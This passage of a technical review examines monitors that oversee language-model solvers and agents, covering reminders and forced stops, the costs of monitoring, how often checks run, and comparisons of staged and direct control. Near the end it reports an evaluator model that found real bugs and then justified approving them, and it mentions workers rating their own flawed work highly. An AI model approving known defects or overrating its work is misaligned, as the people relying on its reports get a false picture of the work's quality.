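A reminder is the least disruptive intervention if the solver can safely dismiss it. SOMA's reminders alone didn't lower accuracy on overthinking, whereas the warnings in Vasudev's experiments hurt MiniMax on HotPotQA as much as undoing its actions did. One difference is that SOMA's reminder points out something visible in the text for the solver to judge, while the warning was a prediction of failure with an instruction to reconsider. No experiment has swapped the two messages, so the wording may not explain the different results. More detail doesn't reliably help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the stock warning with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unaided score, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

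Reminders are most likely to work when the problem is visible and specific. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), a rule-based monitor sent coding agents a message when they repeated a cycle of actions or skipped a phase of the work. The messages reduced the cycling by over 90%, and the agents solved more of the issues in fewer steps. The researchers tested the monitor on 86 runs already known to have problems, which is where the calculation above predicts the largest benefit. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the messages would affect runs without problems.

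*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) used a model that advises an agent by predicting the consequences of its next action. Most of the advice didn't change what the agent did. The agent acted differently mainly when the advice predicted failure or a lack of progress, and passing on only that advice kept most of the benefit.

A forced stop is easiest to justify when the solver already has an answer, or when further work would only increase the cost. It is risky early in a run, when there is little evidence. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that, like SOMA, accumulates evidence and stops an agent at a threshold, but it cannot do so before the agent's fiftieth step.

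A monitor can notice a problem too late to fix it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came around step 16. Stopping a run at that point can still save tokens, but usually not the task. Monitors reading the runs in progress caught only 3.7–8.7% of failures in time. Timing also mattered in Vasudev's ALFWorld results. Qwen's success rate rose above the 5.8% it managed alone when the system could undo its actions at any point in a run, but fell to 4.3% when the system undid them only late.

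Recording a warning without acting on it makes sense when the solver rarely fails, when the monitor can't identify the right remedy, or when the monitor's probability is neither high nor low. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right. On a set of banking requests in 77 categories, it sorted 79.7% correctly overall and 96.3% of the half it was most confident about. A system could act on the confident half and hold the rest for review.

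A log of interventions also shows how much of an improvement could have come from the monitor's interventions. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) reports that a rule-based monitor raised an agent's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6% by handing failing tasks to a person. But the monitor handed over only 3 of 517 runs, one of which succeeded, so handoffs can account for at most 0.6 of the 7.8 percentage points gained. The average unmonitored run also lasted about ten microseconds, far too short to include a call to a language model.

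Once the outcomes are known, a log shows how often the monitor flags good and bad work, but engineers have to run the same tasks with and without an intervention to learn how many runs it would repair or break. For a solver that succeeds 95% of the time, a 50-task pilot would contain only two or three failures, and engineers would need about 1,000 tasks to see 50 failures.

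## What a second model costs to run

A monitor that repairs more answers than it spoils can still cost more than it saves. Its bill depends on how often it looks at the solver's work, how much text it reads each time and how much it writes in reply. It also depends on the price per token, which usually rises with the size of the model. For one run, with the token counts averaged over the looks,

monitoring cost = looks × (new tokens × reading price + old tokens × rereading price + verdict tokens × writing price)

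Rereading text costs as much as reading it the first time unless the provider caches, or stores, its earlier processing of the text. The run also takes longer if the solver waits for each verdict from the monitor.

### Why reading is cheaper than writing

A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. But writing uses the hardware less efficiently, because the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory on each pass through the network. A model can read 2,000 tokens in a single pass but needs 2,000 passes to write them, and the processor spends much of that time waiting for data. Providers reduce this waste by generating text for many customers at once, but writing still occupies the hardware for longer.

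Anthropic's list price for output is five times its price for input on every Claude model (*Pricing*), and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives the same ratio for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, according to Deußer and colleagues, and its output is free.

### A worked cost in money

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token reasoning trace costs $0.40. Having the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the finished trace once, at $2 per million input tokens, adds $0.04. But a monitor has to read the trace while the solver is still working. If it rereads the trace from the beginning after every 2,000 tokens, it reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 110,000 tokens, or $0.22. With Opus 5.5 as the monitor, at $4 per million input tokens, the same ten readings cost $0.44, which is more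 than the solver's trace cost.

For a trace of T tokens and N evenly spaced looks, the monitor reads T(N + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of looks nearly doubles the bill. Caching removes most of this growth. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, and each reuse renews the five minutes. Rereading stored text costs a twentieth of the input price on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a tenth on the small Haiku 5.5. These are illustrative calculations from the list prices, before the monitor writes anything:

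| Monitor | One reading | Ten growing readings | Ten readings with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.002 | $0.011 | $0.003 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.04 | $0.22 | $0.06 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.08 | $0.44 | $0.12 |

Caching works only while the beginning of the text stays the same, so dropping old reasoning to fit a short window leaves little to reuse. But the short window also limits the cost. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, ten checks by Sonnet 5.5 cost about $0.04 without caching.

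The monitor's output can cost more than its input. With Sonnet 5.5 as the monitor, ten verdicts of 20 tokens each cost $0.002. If it reasons for 1,000 tokens before each verdict, the output costs $0.10, more than all the cached input it reads.

Token counts from different models aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so using a newer model to monitor an older one may mean paying for more tokens than the solver wrote.

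### A worked cost in compute

SOMA's published settings allow a rough estimate of how small a monitor has to be. On the overthinking questions, it cut Qwen3-8B's average output from 4,232 tokens to about 2,708, a saving of about 1,524. With a pause every 256 tokens, Jev looks about ten times. It reads 256 tokens at the first look, 512 at the second and so on, until it reaches its cap of 2,048 at the eighth. The ten looks add up to about 13,300 tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, monitoring saves compute only when

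monitor's size × 13,300 < solver's size × 1,524

The monitor must therefore be less than about 11% of the solver's size, or about 0.9 billion parameters for this solver. Qian and colleagues don't make this calculation, and they don't report the monitor's cost or the delay it causes.

The estimate uses averages, and the break-even size varies widely between sets of questions. The same method gives:

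| Solver and questions | Solver tokens saved | Monitor tokens read | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all questions | 1,524 | 13,300 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B, school word problems | 956 | 3,800 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME problems | 4,850 | 87,000 | 6% |
| DeepSeek model, all questions | 542 | 15,400 | 4% |

Long runs save the most tokens, but the monitor is also least efficient on them, because once the trace exceeds 2,048 tokens, the monitor reads eight tokens for every new one each time it checks.

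Some of the assumptions are too strict. Waiting for a line break can add up to 128 tokens before each pause. If the solver always used all of them, the monitor would run seven times instead of ten, and the overall limit on its size would rise from 11% to 15% of the solver's. A monitor that read each token only once could be up to 56% of the solver's size. *Meta-R1* is close to this case because its monitor sees each passage at most once. Counting parameters and tokens also ignores the fact that hardware processes tokens more efficiently when a model reads them than when it generates them.

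At Jev's price, reading 13,300 tokens costs about $0.00056, so saving 1,524 solver tokens covers the cost if the solver's output is priced above about $0.37 per million tokens. Opus 5.5's output costs more than fifty times that, but output from an 8-billion-parameter model on an engineer's own hardware might cost less than $0.37 per million tokens.

A more capable monitor can cost much more. In Li and colleagues' test of monitors that choose an agent's actions, Jev cost $0.13 per 1,000 decisions, while GPT-6.1 was more accurate but cost about 73 times as much. At those rates, ten checks cost about a tenth of a cent with Jev and ten cents with GPT-6.1. The GPT-6.1 figure includes a discount for batch processing, which can return answers much later, so a live monitor would cost more.

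### A measured bill

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of monitoring coding agents, including the successful runs that a monitor stops by mistake. They trained small models on finished runs to predict from an agent's last three steps whether it would fail. The main version averages the scores of five 7-billion-parameter models. It checks at step 5 and every third step after that, and stops the run if the average is too high. Each check takes one pass through each model, generates no text, and costs about $0.00024.

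The comparison monitors were large language models that read the same three steps and reasoned before giving a probability of failure. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software issues, and SWE-bench Pro, whose runs cost more. The solvers were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column includes the cost of monitoring.

| Tasks and solver | Monitor | Monitoring cost | Successes kept | Change in cost per solved task |
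|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss | $0.44 | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.18 | 90.8% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 91.8% | +116.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | $0.44 | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Verified, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | $127.13 | 95.7% | +34.7% |
| Pro, Luna | StopLoss | $0.20 | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $15.36 | 86.8% | +59.3% |
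| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | $0.30 | 91.6% | −30.6% |
| Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | $34.59 | 95.3% | −26.5% |

In the second and third rows, all 425 runs would have cost $28.44 without a monitor, so Sol's checks cost more than the work they checked.

Let g be the share of the solver's cost that stopping early avoids, m the monitoring cost as a share of the solver's original cost, and r the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. Liang and colleagues show that the cost per solved task changes by the factor

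(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so monitoring pays only if g > m + r. On the Verified runs by Sonnet, Opus 5 had the best AUROC in the study, 0.747. It avoided 16.0% of the solver's cost, but its checks cost 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the successes. On Pro, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive, the same judge saved money.

Much of the judges' cost came from the text they generated. At list prices, having Opus 5 read one of these windows would cost about a cent, but each of its checks on Verified cost nearly eight cents. Liang and colleagues had set the judges to reason at high effort, so a judge that gave a short verdict might cost much less. Their figure for the small monitor leaves out training and idle hardware, but its checks on Luna's Verified runs would have to cost 3.8 times as much to cancel out the saving.

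Cost per solved task can also make a monitor look better than it is. On Pro with Luna, StopLoss reduced the total bill by about 45%, but it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. That is a good trade if the savings can be spent on other tasks, but not if these particular tasks need to be done. On Verified with Luna, the monitor was much less likely to stop a run that would have succeeded, but it caught only 5% of the failures.

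A false alarm does less harm if the system restarts the run instead of abandoning it. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies monitors for robots, calculates the false-alarm rate at which restarting breaks even. It divides the expected saving from stopping failures early by the extra resources a false alarm uses, including those for the reset and the new attempt. A false alarm wastes more work when it comes later in a good run.

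Engineers can also run a cheap monitor on every check and call an expensive one only when the cheap one is unsure. If the cheap monitor costs $0.0002 per check, the expensive one costs $0.02, and 5% of checks use both, the average cost is $0.0012 per check, or 6% of the cost of always using the expensive monitor. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) proves that such a pair is more accurate than the cheap model alone only if the expensive model does better than the cheap one on the cases it receives. Higher average accuracy across all cases isn't enough.

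### How often to look

Frequent looks cost more, but they catch a failure sooner. A simple model shows how to balance the two. The solver writes T tokens, and the monitor looks every D tokens at a cost of c per look, measured in solver tokens. With probability *p*, the solver goes wrong once, at a random point, and wastes every token until the next look. The wait is D/2 on average, so the expected cost is

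cT/D + pD/2

which is lowest when

D = √(2cT/p)

Each time a monitor with 1% of the solver's parameters reads 2,048 tokens, it uses about as much compute as the solver uses to generate 20 tokens. With c = 20, T = 8,000 and *p* = 0.5, the best interval between looks is 800 tokens. The looks use the equivalent of 200 solver tokens, and the expected waste is another 200. The exact interval isn't critical, since doubling or halving it raises the total only from 400 to 500. Looking every 256 tokens raises it to 689.

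The formula assumes that the monitor recognises the failure at the next look and the system stops at once. If the system gives a reminder first and stops the solver one look later, the average wait is 1.5D, and the best interval falls to about 460 tokens. False alarms lengthen the best interval. If one look in 1,000 wrongly ends a run and the replacement run uses 8,000 tokens, false alarms add an average of 8 tokens per look, and the best interval in the original example rises to about 950 tokens.

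SOMA's results show the same diminishing return. Qian and colleagues tested three intervals on a harder set of questions, where Qwen alone averaged 6,745 tokens. SOMA saved 34% of those tokens when the monitor checked every 512 tokens, 42% at every 256, and 48% at every 128. Going from 512 to 256 saved another 540 solver tokens and, counted as before, required about 10,200 more monitor tokens. Going from 256 to 128 saved another 405 and required about 16,400 more. With a monitor that has 4% of the solver's parameters, the first change would save more compute than it adds, but the second would not. The experiment reused the stopping thresholds set for 256, so the savings at the other intervals might improve with their own thresholds.

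This trade-off is older than language models. Under Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's idea of the value of computation, a computation is worth doing only if the expected improvement in the system's next action outweighs the time it takes. If a look uses 20 tokens and catching a failure would save 1,500, the look is worth taking when the chance of a catch is above about 1.3%. A look just before the solver reaches its token limit is worth almost nothing, because few tokens are left to save.

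Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein applied similar reasoning to programs that can stop at any time with a usable answer. According to *Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* (2010), their policy determines when to check the program, let it run or halt it, and includes a penalty for monitoring in the value it maximises. Checks should therefore be closer together when a failure is more likely or when more can still be saved.

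*CC-AOS* (2026) describes the same choice for systems that incur a cost for each observation before making a decision. At each point, the system compares the expected loss from deciding now with the cost of another observation plus the expected loss after it. The better option depends on both that cost and the number of observations remaining, so a fixed interval like SOMA's is simple to run but unlikely to be the best schedule.

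### Whether the solver waits

In SOMA, the solver pauses until Jev replies. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* recorded a median delay of 0.41 seconds for Jev on short medical cases. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, Qwen's average run takes about 42 seconds alone. Under SOMA, it takes 27 seconds of writing plus about 4 seconds of pauses. The DeepSeek model saves only about one second because its writing shrinks much less. With Qwen, a monitor that took longer than about 1.5 seconds per check would make the average run slower, even if it saved tokens.

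That rules out many larger models. *SO-Arena* (2026) found that every open decision model it tested answered within 0.3 seconds on a single high-end processor, tens of times faster than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The best of these open models scored about ten points below Luna, the weaker of the two GPT-6 models.

A parallel monitor reads while the solver keeps writing. This adds little or no delay, but the monitor's verdict doesn't cover what the solver has written since the check began. At 100 tokens a second, the solver writes another 41 tokens during a 0.41-second check and another 1,000 during a 10-second check. The solver may have stopped re-checking by the time the reminder arrives. The system can deliver the reminder late, or it can discard the new text and go back to the point the monitor read, which wastes tokens whenever the monitor flags a problem.

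The choice between blocking and parallel monitoring also affects how often the monitor should check. With blocking, the solver pauses for every check. If only speed matters, each 0.41-second pause counts as 41 tokens of writing, and the formula gives an interval of about 1,150 tokens. With a parallel monitor, the delay matters only when the solver has gone wrong, and its effect is the same at any interval. The monitor can therefore check as often as the budget allows, provided the processor has room for both models.

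Discarding a paragraph of reasoning wastes only tokens, but an agent may be unable to take back an email or a payment it has already sent. An engineer can let the monitor run in parallel while the agent reads and plans, but make the agent wait for the monitor's verdict before any action that can't be undone.

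## Separate and built-in metacognition at the same budget

A monitor uses computing that the solver could have used to think for longer, so a fair test gives both designs the same budget. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, is the closest published test. It compares two agents that have the same models, workers and limit on model calls but decide what to do next in different ways.

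### Staged control and direct control

Each agent has workers, which do the task, and a controller, which assigns the work and chooses the final answer. A worker is one call to a model on reasoning problems, but on programming tasks it is a coding agent that makes many calls.

The Direct Control Agent's controller is one long conversation that accumulates the workers' outputs. The controller picks each action in a single call, with the whole history as input.

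The Meta-Reasoning Agent's controller goes through four stages before each action. Every stage starts with a fresh context and may take several calls:

- Assess reads the workers' new outputs and a short summary of the run so far, then rewrites the summary.
- Propose lists possible next steps. It doesn't see the remaining budget, so it has no reason to leave out a good but expensive option.
- Evaluate weighs the options against the remaining budget and picks one.
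- Dispatch writes the workers' instructions and selects which earlier outputs each worker will see, or submits an answer.

Suppose the workers have produced a promising proof that depends on an unproved lemma. The Assess stage records the gap. Propose might list proving the lemma, checking the rest of the argument or starting again as options. Evaluate may select proving the lemma as the best use of the remaining calls, and Dispatch sends a worker the proof with instructions to work only on the lemma. The summary can stay short because the full outputs remain in a memory that later stages can search.

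Controller calls count towards the allowance, so staging leaves fewer calls for the workers. Each staged cycle takes at least four controller calls. If a staged cycle on a reasoning problem launches four workers, at most half of its calls go to the task, compared with four-fifths under direct control.

### The results

Dahal and colleagues ran both agents with three models. The three reasoning benchmarks were IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 hard proofs), ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) and LongCoT-mini (507 problems with long chains of steps). The fourth benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The table gives scores for direct control first and staged control second. All scores are at the largest allowance, which was 100 calls for the reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 for ProgramBench.

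| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Staged control scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with mean gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points on the three reasoning benchmarks. Many of the individual gains are tiny. With Opus, the gain on ARC-AGI-2 is three puzzles, and the gain on the proofs is worth less than one complete proof. Dahal and colleagues don't claim that each difference is statistically significant. But if the two designs were equally good and the comparisons independent, staged control would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of scoring higher in all 12. The comparisons share problems and prompts, so they aren't fully independent,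 but they are still better evidence that staged control scores higher than of how much higher it scores.

With smaller call budgets, staging sometimes scored lower than direct control. With Opus on ProgramBench, it scored 56.6% at 400 calls, against 62.7% for direct control. It was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5 at 400 calls. Dahal and colleagues attribute this to overhead that staging needs time to make up for. But the fixed overhead of four calls per cycle may not be enough to explain a six-point loss. If a coding worker uses 40 calls, those four are less than a tenth of the cycle. The stages may have used many more than four calls, or the early decisions may have been worse.

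Neither agent is an example of built-in metacognition in the strict sense, because direct control also separates the controller from the workers. The nearest examples in the study are coding agents that do the work and direct it in one context. With GPT-5.5, staged control beat one of these, Codex, by 13.5 points. With Opus, it beat Claude Code by only 1.7, and direct control scored 0.2 points below Claude Code. With that model, then, moving control out of the working context brought nothing until the controller also had stages, a summary and a memory. (The experimenters had turned off both products' own tools and made them work through a single command channel, which may have held them back.)

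The agents also used the same model for every role. The study can therefore support separating roles and contexts, but it doesn't show whether the controller should be a different model from the solver.

### Equal allowances, unequal work

The two agents had the same call budget but used different amounts of it. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after roughly 216 of its 1,200 calls, or about 18%. Across the three models, staged control used between 89% and 101% of its budget, and it could go slightly over because the system let workers finish. Staged control's 7.8-point gain with GPT-5.5 therefore came with about five times as many calls as direct control used.

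The prompts may explain part of the gain. On the reasoning benchmarks, the prompt for the Assess stage includes the instruction "Default to CONTINUE". On ProgramBench, the Evaluate stage has to continue if one more worker would add anything. The direct controller's only stopping instruction is to finish when the implementation is ready. Giving both controllers the same stopping instruction would show how much of the gain comes from persistence alone.

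Persistence probably isn't the whole explanation. With Opus, direct control used 376 calls when allowed 400 and 768 when allowed 1,200, but its score rose by only 2.6 points. It scored higher at the middle allowance than at the largest, so extra calls didn't always help.

For such cases, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that researchers can show an advantage for a system of communicating agents only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource being matched. They can show that there is no advantage with a baseline that used no more. The rule is meant for comparisons with systems whose parts don't communicate, but the same reasoning applies here. By that standard, the GPT-5.5 result on ProgramBench doesn't establish an advantage at equal calls. The Opus result at 400 calls is firmer evidence against staging on short runs, because direct control did better with 376 calls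 and the staged agent probably used at least as many.

Using the same number of calls also doesn't mean using the same number of tokens, and this bias may run in the opposite direction. On the longest proof runs with Opus, the direct controller's history passed a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens at four characters per token. The staged controller's summary was usually thousands to tens of thousands of characters long. One direct-control decision could therefore require reading as much text as dozens of staged calls, although the staged controller also reads new outputs and anything it retrieves from memory. Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time.

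The comparison also changes the stages, the short summary and the memory all at once. Nobody has tested a direct controller that periodically summarises its history, but it might make up much of the difference without stages, because a long history makes it harder for a model to find what matters.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

A run succeeds only if some worker produces a right answer and the controller then submits it:

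success rate = share of runs with a right answer × share of those runs that submit it

Dahal and colleagues call the first factor coverage and the second selection. Suppose a right answer appears in 70% of runs and the controller submits it in 90% of those, so the success rate is 63%. Raising coverage to 80% would increase the success rate to 72%, while perfect selection at the original coverage would increase it to 70%.

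Selection is closer to a monitor's job than coverage, which can rise just because the workers do more. Much of the measured gain was in coverage. With Gemini on LongCoT-mini, coverage rose by 10 points and the score by 9.2. To measure selection, the study compared each submission with a random pick from the most developed answers in the run. By this measure, direct control was slightly ahead of staged control with Gemini on LongCoT-mini. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, staged control beat the random pick by 11 points, while direct control beat it by 3, so selection improved in some settings.

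The verdicts from the Assess stage are the study's most direct evidence about monitoring. Each worker rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and the controller put each answer in one of three classes, from likely correct to fundamentally flawed. On the proofs with Gemini, the workers' ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The controller's lead was smaller with the other two models, and with GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini, the workers' ratings were almost as good as the controller's verdicts.

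The worker rates its work in the same reply that produced it, the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias, while the controller reads the work in a fresh context. The argument from perspective therefore predicts the Gemini result, and a difference in ability doesn't explain it because both judgements came from the same model. But the controller also had other advantages, since it could compare several attempts and its instructions warned that workers tend to rate flawed work highly. The direct controller recorded no verdicts, so we can't tell from the study whether it judged the workers' answers less well.

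Staged control did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, despite being the better judge. Dahal and colleagues suspect, from a preliminary look at the runs, that the extra checking led the model to change answers that were already right.

### Comparisons at equal tokens

Other researchers have matched the number of tokens, though mostly for systems without a monitor. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. One design split its budget evenly among two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic that looked for pitfalls. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for a debate design and 36.5% for the design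 with the skeptic. They report that the single agent matched or beat the others at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. The budget covered only reasoning tokens, so it excluded the extra text that agents in the other designs had to read.

They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages it would pass to a second agent. Because M is made from C, it can't contain more information about Y:

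I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The best possible reader of C therefore does at least as well as the best possible reader of M. The proof is sound, but real models are not the best possible readers. Tran and Kiela predict that splitting the work becomes competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, and a controller with a million characters of history may well do so. The inequality also doesn't count against a monitor that reads everything the solver can read, because such a monitor loses no information through the message.

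In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems for the same problem. The multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model in 123 comparisons that also had a sampled baseline, usually a vote among several independent answers. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared. Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent system did no better than the baseline in 74%. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often such gains fail in general. Most of the systems were also debates or similar arrangements.

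*PACE* describes how communication can still help when the agents have different information, when their errors are less alike, or when an outside check rejects bad changes. SOFAI-LM's exact checker provided such a check. A language model that monitors another from the same text has to rely mainly on the two models' errors being less alike.

The main result in favour of separation at equal tokens comes from *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*. Its agent, which divides a task among separate contexts, used 12.9 times as many tokens on average as the designs it was compared with. To match the budgets, the researchers ran the strongest competing design on each benchmark repeatedly with Qwen3-32B until it had used as many tokens as the agent, then took a majority vote. Voting changed the competing designs' scores by at most 2.4 points, and the agent stayed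 ahead on all four benchmarks. However, the agent also relied on five to ten human-written examples for each benchmark showing how to break such tasks down. Without them its scores fell by about 70% on average, so separate contexts alone evidently weren't enough.

No published test seems to compare a solver-monitor pair with a single model trained for metacognition at equal total compute, counting both training and use. In the closest test, Wan and colleagues compared their trained pair, ReMA, with a single model trained to plan before it solves. Both sides used the same starting model and training problems, but that doesn't guarantee equal compute, and the main version of ReMA tested planning more than monitoring.

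A proper test would give both approaches the same total processor hours. Some of those hours would go to training the solver to monitor itself in one approach, and to building and running a separate monitor in the other.

### Paying once or paying on every run

Built-in metacognition costs money in training, and then again in use if the solver writes longer traces to check itself. A separate monitor may need little or no training, but somebody has to pay for it on every run. If the two designs work equally well, they cost the same after

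N = (extra training cost − monitor's set-up cost) / (monitoring cost per run − self-monitoring cost per run)

Take some invented figures. Training a solver to monitor itself costs an extra $60,000, and its self-checks add $0.01 to each run. A separate monitor costs $10,000 to set up and test, and $0.03 per run. Then

N = (60,000 − 10,000) / (0.03 − 0.01) = 2.5 million runs

The trained solver is cheaper than the separate monitor only if it does more than 2.5 million runs before it is replaced. A developer who replaces the solver every six months, and has to repeat the training each time, would need about 14,000 runs a day to break even.

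Different per-run costs could easily change the answer. If the trained solver's self-checks cost $0.03 or more per run, the training never pays for itself. But training can also shorten traces. In the tests of *Meta-R1*, training the smaller solver to stop earlier saved more tokens than the standard monitor did. If training in the example lowered the cost of each run by $0.01 instead of raising it by $0.01, the break-even point would fall to 1.25 million runs. A monitor's net cost also falls if it saves solver tokens.

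The formula assumes that both setups perform equally well. If using a separate monitor costs $0.02 more per run but leads to two more solved tasks in every hundred, each extra solved task costs $1, and whether that is worth paying depends on the task.

The comparison also depends on who is paying. A company that sells a model can spread the training cost over all its customers. A customer who rents the model usually can't retrain it as freely, and may have to choose between a separate monitor and instructions in the prompt.

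### Whether the advantage lasts

Several studies suggest that separation becomes less useful as models improve. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that multi-agent systems offered less benefit with more capable models, which were better at handling long contexts and using tools. They recommend sending some requests to a single agent and others to several, and report that this raised accuracy by 1.1–12% and cut costs by up to 20%.

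*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that used the same model. On one business system, ERPNext, the pair did better than the single agent on 24 tasks, 13 of them labelled hard. But the benefit was smaller with more capable models, and the paper concludes that the pair mainly makes up for weaknesses in the model.

In a post about building applications with Claude, an engineer at Anthropic describes the same change from one model to the next, based on a small number of builds. A separate evaluator clicked through each application and sent the generator a list of bugs. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, it became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the generator handled well alone, but still helped on the hardest parts. The first version of the full system,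 which also included a planner, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The engineer also found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Even so, the evaluator at first tended to find real bugs and then justify approving them.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, since a better solver leaves a monitor fewer errors to repair, but that doesn't produce one threshold for every task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study led by Kim (2026) in which coordination stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) looked for the same pattern in agents that help simulated customers under a written policy. The single agent was the better choice at every level of capability, including the lowest. However, only two settings were clearly below 45%,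 and replacing the simulated customer turned one tie into a 10-point gain for the multi-agent system. The paper points out that customers supply information turn by turn, so the agents can't divide the task in advance. A monitor doesn't need to divide the task, so this result may not apply to it.

The results from Dahal and colleagues don't follow the pattern either. Every direct-control score in their table is above 45%, and staging still helped. The lowest starting score also didn't bring the largest gain. On ARC-AGI-2, the three models started within two points of each other and gained between 2.5 and 6.7 points. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 started almost 17 points above Gemini and gained four times as much. Dahal and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model behaves as a controller, and to the task, the prompts and the workers' ability.

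In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents*, the average gain over the best rival was 12.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, 36.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 25.4% with a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family. This could mean a model has to be fairly capable before it can divide a task well. All three are much weaker than the models Dahal and colleagues used, so the trend may not continue for models as strong as theirs.

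Most of these studies hold the tasks fixed while the models change, so a shrinking gain may show only that the tasks have become easy, as happened with the simpler parts of the Anthropic builds. Developers tend to give better models longer and harder work, and staged control did best on longer runs. To rule out easier tasks as the cause, researchers would have to make the tasks harder for each new solver until it failed as often as the last one did, and then measure what the monitor added.
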